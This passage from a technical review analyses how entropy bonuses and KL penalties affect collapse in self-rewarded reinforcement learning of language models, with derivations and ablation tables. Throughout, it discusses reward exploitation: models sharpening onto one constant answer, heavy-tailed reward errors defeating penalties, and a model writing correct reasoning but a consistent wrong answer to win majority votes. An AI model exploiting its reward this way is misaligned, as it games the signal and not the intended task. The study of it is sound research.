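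Mistral had more success with adjusting GRPO's clip on probability changes. With the usual upper limit of 1.2 times the old probability, a token at 1% gets no further reinforcement beyond 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. The clip therefore holds back rare tokens more than common ones. Raising the upper limit kept entropy up on mathematics and let it fall at a reasonable rate on the mixture. Mistral used limits of 1.26 to 1.28 for its main model. The exploration problem in these runs could therefore be fixed, but the entropy bonus was the wrong way to fix it.

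Verma (2026) takes the same view of bonuses in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*. After the search agent's entropy collapsed, Verma tried two strengths of bonus. The stronger one turned the agent's output into incoherent noise. The book gives conflicting accounts of the weaker one. One chapter says that the original collapse returned, while an appendix describes a slower explosion with a temporary peak in accuracy. Verma concludes that a bonus has "no stable setting", because the pressure on entropy changes during training and a fixed bonus can't adjust to it.

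Two runs are weak support for such a general claim, and Verma's program also rewarded search behaviour, so the case is less clean than Mistral's. But a more targeted method, Clip-Cov, did stabilize the same agent. It limits updates on the few tokens where high probability and high advantage most strongly coincide, since those updates do most to concentrate the distribution. With Clip-Cov, entropy oscillated less and less and drifted slowly from about 0.73 to 0.64.

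### Why a fixed bonus works badly in language models

Entropy bonuses are standard in reinforcement learning for games and robotics, where they often help a lot. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, explains the difference with a bound on how far a trained policy can fall short of the best possible reward. Suppose training with a bonus of strength $\alpha$ has nearly settled, so that the gradient of the combined objective is no larger than $\epsilon$. For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each token in each context, the shortfall is then at most

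$$\frac{\epsilon^2}{2\alpha C} + \alpha \ln \frac{V^{T}}{N^*},$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, $T$ is the maximum length of a response, $N^*$ is the number of optimal responses and $C$ depends on the policy. Without a bonus, the shortfall is bounded by a multiple of $\epsilon$ instead of $\epsilon^2$. The smaller power is the benefit of the bonus, since $\epsilon$ is small late in training. The second term is its cost, which comes from pulling the policy towards random choices. It grows with the ratio of all possible responses to optimal ones.

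In a game with 10 possible moves and 100 steps, the logarithm is at most 230, so multiplying it by $\alpha = 0.002$ gives at most 0.46. For a solution of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000, the logarithm is about 11,900 and the product is about 24, even though the reward can't exceed 1. A billion optimal solutions instead of one would lower the logarithm by only 21. A bound this loose no longer provides the usual guarantee of good performance, though it doesn't prove that the bonus does harm.

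Shen also checked the idea in an artificial task with 100,000 possible actions. A bonus helped when 10 or 15 of the actions were optimal, but not when only a few were.

*Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) describes how an entropy bonus can make entropy explode. The entropy formula contains the logarithm of each probability, which gives great weight to the huge number of tokens with probabilities near zero. If a model is certain of its next token, moving 1% of the probability to a single sensible alternative raises entropy by 0.056 nats. Spreading the same 1% evenly over 150,000 tokens raises it by 0.175 nats. The bonus therefore rewards the second change about three times as much, although nearly all of those tokens are nonsense in context.

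Length makes the problem much worse. If each token has a 1% chance of being nonsense, about 90% of ten-token answers contain no nonsense, compared with about 1 in 23,000 solutions of 1,000 tokens.

In the main experiment, Shen trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH, a set of competition problems with known answers. Under plain GRPO, entropy was largely gone after about 175 steps. With a fixed entropy-bonus coefficient of 0.002, entropy started fluctuating wildly at around the same point. Test scores levelled off at about the same time in both runs, and the best average over six benchmarks was 0.450 without the bonus and 0.452 with it. Shen's method, which ignores the least likely tokens and adjusts the coefficient during training, reached 0.468.

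### When an entropy term does work

An entropy term can pass the test if its strength adapts. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the DAPO problems with correct answers. Shafayat and colleagues used the same model and problems in the run that ended in `\boxed{1}`. Before training, Jin, Gao and colleagues measured the model's entropy on 1,000 prompts and used the result as a floor. They applied the entropy bonus only while entropy was below the floor, raising its coefficient a little at every step, and lowered the coefficient while entropy was above it.

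Entropy dropped sharply at first, then recovered and stayed near the floor. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and passed that of plain GRPO. Plain GRPO had improved quickly, then levelled off while its entropy collapsed. The regularizer removed an obstacle to learning, as it should if lost exploration is the cause.

However, restoring entropy does not necessarily restore accuracy. Across the runs of Jin and colleagues, the correlation between entropy and average accuracy was 0.42 on AIME 2024, 0.05 on AIME 2025 and −0.89 on a coding benchmark. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several training methods on Qwen2.5-3B, also with correct-answer rewards. Clip-Cov was one of the most accurate methods but finished with some of the lowest entropy. An ablation that reports only an entropy curve therefore can't show whether the bonus fixed the underlying problem.

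### How many cases does the test classify correctly?

The table applies the simple form of the test, in which prevention means a pathology and any other result means exploitation.

| Case | Likely cause | Result of regularization | Verdict | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues, lost format reward | Pathology | KL penalty prevented it | Pathology | Yes |
| Liao and colleagues, empty tags | Exploitation | Occurred with the KL penalty probably on | Exploitation | Yes |
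| Liu and colleagues, learned judge | Exploitation | Continued at every KL weight | Exploitation | Yes |
| *Magistral*, entropy | Pathology | Bonus failed, in opposite ways on two datasets | Exploitation | No |
| Verma, entropy | Pathology | Both strengths of bonus failed | Exploitation | No |
| Shen, early plateau | Pathology | Fixed bonus barely helped | Exploitation | No |
| Jin and colleagues, early plateau | Pathology | Adaptive bonus prevented it | Pathology | Yes |

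The KL-penalty test gives the right answer in all three of its cases, but two of them come from one paper, and the early-stopping result shows how a heavier penalty could have given the wrong answer. The fixed-entropy-bonus test gives the wrong answer every time. Seven cases are too few to estimate error rates, but fixed bonuses seem to fail often enough under correct rewards that another failure would be weak evidence about the cause.

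The explosions also affect how to interpret a change in the form of collapse. Random text earns the entropy bonus, so a run can go from repetitive, low-entropy text to random, high-entropy text even when the original reward is correct. The change is therefore evidence of a badly set bonus, not of a flaw in the original reward. In a self-rewarded run, any check that the new text earns a high self-reward has to leave out the bonus.

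## How strong must a KL penalty be before its failure means anything?

The run by Shafayat and colleagues collapsed with a KL penalty of β = 0.001, and He and colleagues tested β = 0.005. Both values are far too small to stop a working optimizer from exploiting a majority-vote reward. If the majority answer starts with 40% of the samples, keeping it from rising above 90% requires a β of about 0.38, more than 70 times the larger value. The failure at 0.005 therefore doesn't show whether a KL penalty can stop exploitation. It may still be evidence against an optimization pathology as the cause of the collapse, because penalties this small have stabilized some unstable runs that used correct answers for the reward.

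A heavy penalty can reverse the inference. If the exploit adds more penalty than reward, a working optimizer should avoid it, so a collapse suggests a fault in the training or the penalty. Whether a penalty is heavy enough for this depends on which policy scores highest under the penalized objective.

### The best policy under a penalty

Take one problem and suppose for now that every solution $y$ has a fixed reward $r(y)$. Training looks for the probabilities $\pi(y)$ that maximize

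$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one solution to another can't raise the total. This requires $r(y) - \beta \ln(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$ to have the same value for every solution, which gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is a standard result, and He and colleagues build their theory on it.

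The majority vote pays either 1 or 0, so if the majority answer has a share $q$ in the reference policy, its share $p$ at the optimum satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

So training can multiply the odds of the rewarded answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ before the penalty stops it. The table applies this formula to answers with three different starting shares, so its figures are calculated rather than measured.

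| β | Factor on the odds | Final share from 0.4 | Final share from 0.01 | Final share from 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.000003 |
| 0.38 | 14 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.00001 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 0.9999 | 0.996 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 490 million | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.998 |
| 0.005 | 7 × 10⁸⁶ | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |

At β = 0.005, the majority answer ends with a share of effectively 1, so perfect optimization of the penalized objective produces complete sharpening.

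The same formula applies to a label control, which rewards the correct answer. If the starting model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, a penalty of 0.38 caps its accuracy on that problem at 12%. A penalty strong enough to restrain sharpening therefore also prevents most learning on hard problems.

A light penalty doesn't slow sharpening much either. Write $L = \ln(p/(1-p))$ for the log-odds of the majority answer, and consider an idealized training process in which $L$ changes at the rate

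$$L' = 1 - \beta(L - L_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The 1 is the difference in reward between the majority answer and the others, and the second term is the pull of the penalty. Going from a share of 0.4 to 0.99 raises $L$ by 5. With β = 0.005, the pull reaches only 0.025, and the rise takes 1.3% longer than it would without a penalty. The delay He and colleagues measured at this strength was also small, about 40 steps.

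### Fixed and moving references

In the convergence theorem of He and colleagues, the majority answer becomes certain for any KL coefficient β because the reference moves with the policy. Each update can multiply the odds of that answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, so $k$ complete updates multiply them by $e^{k/\beta}$, as much as a fixed reference would allow with a coefficient of $\beta/k$.

With β = 1, a starting share of 0.4 and a moving reference, the share rises to 0.64 after one update, 0.83 after two and 0.99 after five, because the penalty limits only the size of each step. A fixed reference with the same β would limit the total distance moved, holding the share at 0.64 however long training lasted.

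The theorem also allows for updates that go only a fraction $\eta$ of the way to their optimum. Near the end of sharpening, each such update multiplies the remaining probability of the other answers by

$$1 - \eta\,(1 - e^{-1/\beta}).$$

At β = 0.005, the exponential is negligible and the factor is $1-\eta$, the same as with no penalty. Even under the theorem, the penalty noticeably slows sharpening only when β is a sizeable fraction of 1.

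He et al. checked the theorem by training on single problems with 1,024 samples per step. On the four problems they report, the majority answer never changed, and its share rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% by step 50. This is good evidence of sharpening, but their default settings include no KL penalty, so the check probably doesn't test how β affects sharpening.

The fixed-reference calculation applies to most ablations, but some training systems fall between the two cases because they periodically replace the reference with a newer copy of the model. Each replacement allows the odds to grow by another factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. Ten replacements at β = 1 allow about 60,000-fold growth, as a fixed reference would at β = 0.09. Comparing coefficients across papers therefore requires knowing whether the reference stayed fixed.

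### When the reward depends on agreement

A self-reward also changes as the model changes, which the fixed-reward calculation leaves out. The simplest example is a reward equal to the share of the model's answers that agree with the one being scored. EMPO, one of the methods He and colleagues survey, uses this kind of reward.

Suppose that a problem has two possible answers, A and B, and that the reference gives each of them half the time. If the model answers A with probability $p$, an A earns $p$ and a B earns $1-p$, so the difference is $2p-1$. With $L$ now the log-odds of A, the idealized training process becomes

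$$L' = (2p-1) - \beta L.$$

The undecided state, $p = 1/2$ and $L = 0$, is always an equilibrium, but not always a stable one. For small $L$, $2p-1$ is approximately $L/2$, so $L' \approx (\tfrac{1}{2}-\beta)L$. A small lead for either answer therefore grows if β is below 1/2 and shrinks to zero if β is above it. Ding's formula for majority votes in groups of three gives the same threshold, because adding the penalty turns it into $p(1-p)[(2p-1)-\beta L]$, and the positive factor $p(1-p)$ doesn't affect the sign.

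The change below the threshold is quite abrupt. The model settles with 86% of its answers the same at β = 0.4 and 99% at β = 0.21. Above the threshold, the model can still sharpen somewhat if the reference already favors one answer. For example, a model that starts with 60% of its answers the same settles at 68% when β = 1.

Hwang and Hwang (2026) extend the analysis to more than two answers in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* They prove that, with $n$ equally likely answers and the same agreement reward, an entropy bonus keeps the undecided state stable only if its coefficient is above $1/n$. The same threshold applies to a KL penalty towards a uniform reference, which is equivalent to an entropy bonus. The threshold for preventing collapse therefore falls as the number of possible answers grows.

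Reversing a collapse takes a stronger penalty than preventing one. With 16 answers, the undecided state is stable at penalties above 0.0625, but a collapsed state can persist at penalties up to 0.193. Between these values, the outcome depends on where training starts. A penalty of 0.1 could prevent collapse if added at the first step, but it would not bring back a model that has already collapsed.

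The majority-vote reward requires a stronger penalty than the agreement reward because an answer with even a narrow lead can earn the full reward. Hwang and Hwang computed thresholds for ten equally likely answers and groups of 16 samples, using a penalty that pulls the model towards equal probabilities. The undecided state was stable at penalty strengths above 0.0875 with the agreement reward, but only above 0.363 with the majority vote. Groups of 64 raised the majority-vote threshold to 0.623, since an answer with a narrow lead wins the vote more often in a larger group.

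GRPO's usual KL penalty exerts the same pull when the reference is even, so Hwang and Hwang can compare their thresholds with the coefficient of 0.001 used in TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), a well-known majority-vote method. That coefficient is more than 300 times too small to meet the thresholds. The comparison is rough, as they acknowledge, because a real reference isn't even and the real penalty acts on tokens instead of whole answers, but a factor of 300 leaves a lot of room for error.

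### Why does a model give every problem the same answer?

The calculations so far explain why a model would become certain of each problem's own majority answer. But the Shafayat run ended with the same answer to every problem, an outcome the penalized objective doesn't favour.

If a problem's majority answer has a reference share of 0.4, becoming certain of that answer adds $\ln(1/0.4)$, or 0.9 nats, of KL divergence from the reference. If the reference gives the answer "1" only once in a million tries, becoming certain of "1" adds at least $\ln(10^6)$, or 13.8 nats, and more if the reasoning changes as well. All the samples agree in both cases, so the self-reward is 1 in each. With any positive β, a model that becomes certain of each problem's majority answer therefore scores higher than a model that always answers "1".

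At the strength Shafayat and colleagues used, β = 0.001, the difference is only about 0.013 of reward per problem. That is less than half the 0.031 that one more sample agreeing with the majority adds to the mean reward in one of their groups of 32.

So the outcome that didn't happen scores slightly better under the objective, and something in the training dynamics has to explain why the run reached the other one. The cause could be parameters shared between problems, as in Ding's model, rather than a fault.

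A collapsed model stays collapsed because once every sample is "1", the vote rewards "1". At β = 0.05, an answer with a reference probability of one in a million keeps a probability of 0.998 while it is rewarded, so it continues to win the vote. At β = 0.1, its probability would fall to 0.02, and the old majority answer would win instead. The boundary is at β = $1/\ln(0.4/10^{-6})$, or about 0.078, where 0.4 is the old majority answer's reference probability.

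Below this penalty strength, even a perfect optimizer can stay at the constant answer, because the vote still rewards it. Above it, a model that stays collapsed isn't maximizing the penalized objective. If the code applies the KL penalty as defined, a working optimizer exploiting the reward would then be a poor explanation for the collapse.

The random text in the Shafayat run is harder to explain than the constant answer. The formula for the optimum multiplies the probability of every solution with the same reward by the same factor, so it preserves their relative frequencies. A model at the optimum would still write mostly sensible solutions, whichever answer they led to. Unrelated tokens add to the KL divergence without raising the reward. If each adds 5 nats, 200 of them add 1,000 nats, and even β = 0.001 gives a penalty of 1, which cancels the whole reward. The text likely drifted because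 the vote depends only on the final answer and the penalty did too little to correct the drift.

In an experiment by He and colleagues, accuracy also fell further than the objective implies. They sampled solutions to 1,024 problems once, used majority votes among those solutions to fix the rewards, and made 1,024 updates without sampling again. The majority-vote reward reached 1.0, while accuracy on three benchmarks fell to zero. They take this to confirm that training can reach the theoretical optimum. But at that optimum the model gives the original majority answer to every training problem, which doesn't imply zero accuracy on other problems. The model also couldn't influence the votes, since they were fixed in advance. The loss of accuracy looks more like an optimization pathology caused by repeated updates on stale samples.

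### The same coefficient can mean different penalties

All of these thresholds assume that the code applies the penalty in the objective. Computing the exact KL divergence would mean summing over every possible text, so training programs estimate it from samples. Two estimators are common. With $\rho = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ for a sampled token, they are

$$K_1 = -\ln \rho, \qquad K_3 = \rho - 1 - \ln \rho.$$

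Both KL estimators are correct on average. A training program can either subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the loss and differentiate it. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) worked out the average gradient for each of the four combinations of estimator and placement. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with correct answers, using KL coefficients from 0.05 to 1.

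| Estimator and placement | Average effect | Training |
|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ in the reward | The intended penalty | Stable |
| $K_1$ in the loss | No penalty | Often unstable |
| $K_3$ in the reward | A distorted penalty | Partial or complete collapse |
| $K_3$ in the loss | A penalty on a different divergence | Stable |

With $K_1$ in the loss, the penalty's gradient averages to zero because the model's own samples push its log-probabilities up and down equally. The penalty adds only noise, so an ablation that uses it this way would not test a KL penalty even at β = 1.

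$K_3$ in the reward is worse. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse to high bias and variance in the gradient. The bias takes a simple form when the model makes a single choice between answers. On average, training then reduces

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta),$$

and the second part pushes the model away from the reference. With two answers and an even reference, this quantity is 0 for an undecided model and −0.98 for one that is 99% certain. The supposed penalty therefore encourages the model to concentrate on one answer, and a heavier coefficient encourages it more. The collapses in these runs happened under correct rewards, so exploitation can't explain them. A self-rewarded run with the same arrangement might collapse because of its regularizer.

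Shah and colleagues also give some of the best evidence that a light penalty can fix unstable training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, a set of arithmetic puzzles with checkable answers, and deliberately used samples from earlier versions of the model. Where training was unstable without a penalty, β = 0.005 stabilized it with either $K_1$ in the reward or $K_3$ in the loss. If the same penalty fails in a self-rewarded run, stale samples are a less likely cause of the collapse, at least when the lag is similar.

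GRPO normally puts $K_3$ in the loss. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that this acts on the final policy like the KL divergence with its arguments swapped, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. The swapped version mainly penalizes a model for abandoning answers the reference gives, and much less for adopting answers the reference hardly ever gives.

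Swapping the direction of the KL divergence weakens the protection against a constant answer. Suppose a model becomes 99% certain of one answer and leaves the others in their original proportions. The standard divergence is 0.9 nats if the reference model gave that answer a probability of 0.4, and 13.6 nats if it gave a probability of one in a million. The swapped divergence is 2.1 nats in the first case and 4.6 in the second.

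Vojnovic and Yun also derive the final policy for two answers and large groups, ignoring GRPO's clip. The rewarded answer ends with a share of at least

$$\frac{1}{1+\beta^2},$$

however rare it was in the reference, as long as its probability wasn't zero. At β = 0.1 this is 0.99, compared with 0.02 for the one-in-a-million answer under the standard penalty. If all the other answers are treated as one, the constant answer in the earlier example would go on winning the vote up to a β of about 1.6 instead of 0.078. A model that stays collapsed at β = 0.1 under GRPO's usual penalty is therefore still compatible with exploitation by a working optimizer.

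Keeping a majority answer that starts with a 40% share from rising above 90% also takes a larger coefficient in this setting, 0.6 instead of 0.38. The default in TRL, a popular training library, was 0.04 when Vojnovic and Yun wrote their paper. At that value, the rewarded answer's share rises to at least 99.8%.

Part of the difference arises because GRPO divides the reward term by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma$, but does not divide a penalty in the loss. Relative to the original reward, the penalty's effective coefficient is therefore $\beta\sigma$. For a reward of 0 or 1 with a share $p$ of ones, $\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.5 at an even split, 0.3 at 90% agreement and 0.1 at 99%. A nominal β of 0.005 acts like 0.0025 at an even split and 0.0005 at 99% agreement, so the penalty weakens as the model sharpens. In Hwang and Hwang's ten-answer example, dividing only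 the reward raised the majority-vote threshold from 0.363 to 0.806.

These are averages over large groups. In small groups near the end of sharpening, the samples often all agree, so only the penalty acts. The Shafayat run used RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so its coefficient of 0.001 didn't shrink.

If a GRPO program subtracts the KL penalty from the reward before dividing by the group's standard deviation, the division rescales both. In a unanimous group, only the penalty differs between samples, and the division scales those differences to a standard size whatever the value of β. A coefficient of 0.001 can have as much effect as a coefficient of 1 in such groups. Papers that report only "KL coefficient 0.001" could therefore be describing penalties that differ in strength by orders of magnitude.

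### Can a strong enough penalty always stop exploitation?

For some rewards, a KL penalty fails at any strength. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies rewards that equal the true utility plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than exponentially, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward with no more utility than the starting model. If the error is light-tailed, the best policies reach arbitrarily high utility as the KL penalty loosens.

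Heavy-tailed reward errors can defeat the penalty. Suppose the reference model writes a useless text once in a million tries, and an error gives that text a reward of 10,000. A model that writes it 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before has a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats, but its average reward rises by 100. Only a very large β would make the penalty outweigh this gain, and even rarer texts with larger errors would defeat that β too. Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of several reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, though they warn that future rewards may behave differently.

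The majority-vote reward can't have this problem, because it never exceeds 1. The same 1% shift could raise the expected reward by at most 0.01, which outweighs the penalty on 0.08 nats of KL only if β is below about 0.12. More generally, if the reward is between 0 and 1, any change that adds more than $1/\beta$ nats of KL loses more to the penalty than it gains in reward. The limit is 10 nats at β = 0.1, 200 at 0.005 and 1,000 at 0.001. With the standard penalty and a fixed reference, a large enough β makes the penalty on any given exploit exceed its reward gain.

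Self-certainty has no such ceiling. Up to a constant, it is the average of $-\ln \pi_\theta(v)$ over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, so it grows without limit as the model drives unlikely tokens towards zero probability. Suppose half of the vocabulary holds 0.1% of the probability at each step. Making all those tokens $e^{10}$ times less likely raises the reward by about 5 but adds only about 1 nat to the KL divergence over a solution of 1,000 tokens, so the gain exceeds the penalty even at β = 1. A penalty that is strong relative to a majority-vote reward may therefore be too weak to restrain a certainty reward.

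A bounded reward also doesn't guarantee that the penalty will improve accuracy. On a problem where the majority is wrong, the reward goes to the wrong answer, and the optimal policy gives that answer at least its original probability for every β. Even the heaviest penalty can at best return the model to its starting accuracy on that problem.

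## What did the KL ablations on self-rewarded training find?

In most ablations, adding a KL penalty to self-rewarded training slightly delayed collapse or changed how it looked, but accuracy still fell. The main comparisons tried only one coefficient, β = 0.005, so they mostly test whether a light penalty can stabilize training.

### The majority vote

He et al. compared KL coefficients of β = 0 and β = 0.005, keeping their other default settings, which were GRPO, eight solutions to each of 64 problems per step, and one pass through the data. One pass takes about 270 steps on the DAPO problems, which they used in their main runs with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The penalized run gained slightly more early on, but its training varied more, and it collapsed only about 40 steps later than the unpenalized run. They concluded that the benefit didn't justify the instability and extra memory.

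The 40-step delay is small, but as a proportion it is longer than the 1.3% given by the idealized calculation for this coefficient. If both runs collapsed within one pass, the unpenalized run did so by about step 230, which makes the delay at least 17%. The calculation covers sharpening on a single problem, so it needn't match a whole run, and part of the delay could be chance variation between runs.

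It is also unclear what the penalty delayed. In a separate comparison of group sizes, He and colleagues describe majority-vote training with eight solutions per problem and no penalty as stable for the full pass. Those are the default settings, so there should have been no collapse to delay. They may use "collapse" in the KL comparison to mean the gradual decline in their main majority-vote run. If so, the ablation is not direct evidence about a sudden fall like the one in the Shafayat run.

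He and colleagues attribute the higher variance to training oscillating between the self-reward, which sharpens the model, and the penalty, which pulls it back towards the reference policy. At β = 0.005 this seems unlikely if the penalty is in the loss, because its effect is then tiny compared with the reward's. It is more plausible if the code subtracts the penalty from the reward before GRPO's rescaling, which magnifies even a small penalty once the answers in a group agree. Training could then alternate between sharpening the model until the answers agree and moving it back towards the reference policy, which would explain both the variance and the unexpectedly long delay.

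### Can a KL penalty steady a moving reward?

He and colleagues also offer the more general explanation that regularizers designed for fixed rewards can't stabilize a reward that changes with the policy. This would explain why the penalty failed with every kind of self-reward that collapsed, but their ablation doesn't test it. A coefficient of 0.005 allows complete sharpening even under a fixed reward, so the penalty would appear ineffective whether or not the reward changed.

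Shah and colleagues found that the same KL coefficient stabilized training on arithmetic puzzles, where the reward was for correct answers and so didn't change. This seems to favour the explanation, but those runs were unstable because they used samples from earlier versions of the model. In the KL ablation, He and colleagues made one update per batch of fresh samples, so the penalty didn't have that source of instability to correct.

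The claim that KL regularization can't work in self-rewarded training is too strong. He and colleagues' own run with votes fixed in advance lost all its accuracy, so a collapse doesn't require a moving reward. And in Hwang and Hwang's simplified models, a strong enough penalty stabilizes a reward that depends on agreement, even though that reward moves with the policy. A fair test would use a coefficient that can restrain sharpening under a fixed reward, roughly 0.4 to 0.6, and compare votes fixed in advance with votes that the model keeps updating.

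### Certainty rewards and the self-certainty exception

The same change from β = 0 to 0.005 had little effect with the four certainty rewards that He et al. tested. With negative token entropy and average log-probability, the penalty slightly improved label accuracy (here, how often the model's most confident solution to a problem is correct). Both runs still collapsed, as did the run with the probability reward. GRPO rescales all of these rewards to the same spread within a group, so a penalty in the loss has about the same small weight relative to each of them.

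He and colleagues write that the penalty did not prevent eventual collapse "except for Self-Certainty". But the self-certainty run might have lasted the 270 steps without a penalty, in which case its survival is not evidence that the penalty prevents collapse. In their comparison of group sizes, which had no KL penalty, self-certainty training was stable at every size and barely improved. Changing the mini-batch size hardly affected it either.

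Models trained on self-certainty can eventually collapse too. This happened when Ye and colleagues trained for ten passes, and in two of the studies below despite a light penalty. The exception is therefore probably due to He and colleagues' short runs and cautious settings.

### Certainty rewards on programming problems

The most detailed numbers come from *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, which again compared β = 0 with β = 0.005. Its main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to reason by training on a larger model's solutions. The training set had 6,753 competitive programming problems, and the model wrote 16 solutions of up to 8,192 tokens to each. The four rewards were self-certainty, negative token entropy, average log-probability and probability disparity. Probability disparity is the gap in probability between the model's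 two most likely next tokens, averaged over the solution.

The table gives accuracy on LiveCodeBench v5 (279 programming problems) and solution length at the end of each run.

| Reward | Accuracy without KL: peak, end | Accuracy with KL: peak, end | Final length without KL | Final length with KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.2%, 9.3% | 15.0%, 13.0% | 607 tokens | 1,460 tokens |
| Negative token entropy | 16.6%, 13.9% | 16.0%, 12.7% | 8,100 tokens | 1,038 tokens |
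| Average log-probability | 15.1%, 13.9% | 15.3%, 14.2% | 8,000 tokens | 1,170 tokens |
| Probability disparity | 15.0%, 13.3% | 15.9%, 14.1% | 8,180 tokens | 1,170 tokens |

The KL penalty appears to help most when the reward is self-certainty, where final accuracy is 13.0% with the penalty and 9.3% without it. But the first figure is from step 80 and the second is from step 200. By step 90, the run without a penalty had also shortened its solutions to under 1,000 tokens, so the two runs were much more alike at similar steps than the table suggests. Another run without a penalty, which sampled at a lower temperature, was still at 12.8% accuracy at step 100. The penalty did slow the growth in certainty, but most of the difference in final accuracy could come from the extra 120 steps.

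The paper calls the KL penalty beneficial for average log-probability and probability disparity, where the penalized runs' final accuracy was 0.3 and 0.8 percentage points higher. Each score is an average over four solutions to each of 279 problems, or 1,116 solutions, so the gains amount to about three and nine more correct solutions. Chance could easily produce differences that small. With negative token entropy, the penalized run's final accuracy was 1.2 points lower.

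The solution lengths differ much more. With three of the rewards, the runs without a penalty ended close to the limit of 8,192 tokens, while the penalized runs ended at about 1,000 to 1,200. For negative token entropy, the paper says that the penalty changed one form of collapse into the other. But in its main experiment, which had no penalty, all four rewards had produced solutions of 731 to 1,049 tokens by step 100. The long solutions are from steps 150 to 170. Either the solutions became short and then long again, or runs with the same settings can collapse in different ways. In both cases, it is hard to attribute the difference in length to the penalty.

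A similar comparison with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a larger model specialized for code, also found a delay. Under self-certainty, the penalized runs kept longer solutions and lost entropy more slowly, while final accuracy hardly changed under average log-probability and probability disparity. Under negative token entropy, the 7B model's solutions shortened steadily without a penalty, so this pair of runs doesn't show that the penalty changed the form of collapse. The paper again describes the penalty as replacing very long solutions with short ones, but those very long solutions came from the 1.5B model.

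The 1.5B model's label control, which used test cases as the reward and also had no KL penalty, kept its solutions at around 5,300 tokens and reached 15.4% accuracy at step 100. The optimizer settings were therefore stable under a correct reward, which suggests that the self-reward caused the collapse. The KL comparison is weaker evidence for this because the penalty only delayed the collapse, which could happen whether the cause was the self-reward or the optimizer settings.

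### Was the penalty in the Shafayat run a real KL penalty?

The run by Shafayat and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.001 throughout, with no matching run at zero, so it isn't an ablation. The size of the coefficient is one problem with citing the run as a collapse that a KL penalty failed to prevent, but it isn't the only one.

Shafayat and colleagues subtracted the KL penalty from the reward and estimated it with $K_3$. This combination led to partial or complete collapse in Shah and colleagues' experiments, even with correct answers.

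An example with two tokens, A and B, illustrates the problem. Suppose the reference model gives each token a probability of 50%, and training has moved the model to 95% for A and 5% for B. A correct penalty should raise the probability of B, to move the model back toward the reference.

| Sampled token | $\rho = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ | Penalty from $K_1 = -\ln\rho$ | Penalty from $K_3 = \rho - 1 - \ln\rho$ |
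|---|---|---|---|
| A (95%) | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| B (5%) | 10 | −2.30 | 6.70 |

$K_1$ penalizes A and gives B a bonus. $K_3$ penalizes both, but it penalizes B about 40 times as heavily, so a policy gradient that includes this penalty in the reward makes B even rarer. The average penalty in both columns is 0.49 nats, which equals the true KL divergence. A graph of the average penalty during training would therefore look normal, even though the penalty was pushing this choice away from the reference.

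The faulty penalty probably did not cause the collapse by itself. With a coefficient of 0.001, the penalty on B is 0.0067, compared with a reward of 1 for agreeing with the majority. The label control's accuracy kept improving, apparently under the same penalty, since 0.001 was the default in all the experiments. But the distortion grows as the model moves away from the reference, and the label control never moved far, so the penalty might have made the collapse faster or more complete once it had started, perhaps including the drift into random text.

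The run is still good evidence that majority-vote training can collapse, but it isn't evidence about what a working KL penalty would do at 0.001 or any other strength.

### Collapses with a light penalty already on

In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also trained with light penalties throughout. They tried to prevent collapse by changing where the majority vote comes from. In their first method, the model answers a problem and a paraphrase of it, and the majority answer to each version serves as the label for the other. In their second, the votes come from a "teacher", a slowly updated copy of the model.

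Their listed KL coefficients are 0.005 for the first method and 0.001 for the second. For comparison, they also trained models with the ordinary self-rewards under the same setup, so those runs presumably had one of these penalties too. Training on self-certainty or negative entropy collapsed quickly in every setting, and training on the majority vote collapsed in several. The models included Qwen and Llama versions with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, so the failure of light penalties isn't specific to one model.

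Under all three self-rewards, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH-500 collapsed to 2.8%, from between 68% and 77%. Its score on CRUX, a test of reasoning about code, fell from 50.1% to 8.1% under self-certainty but barely changed under the majority vote (53.0% before the collapse and 52.8% after). Zhang and colleagues suggest that the majority-vote model had learned to put a wrong but consistent answer in the answer box, with most of its reasoning intact. In one example, a model trained on the majority vote correctly works out that a sum is 142 and then gives 0 as its answer.

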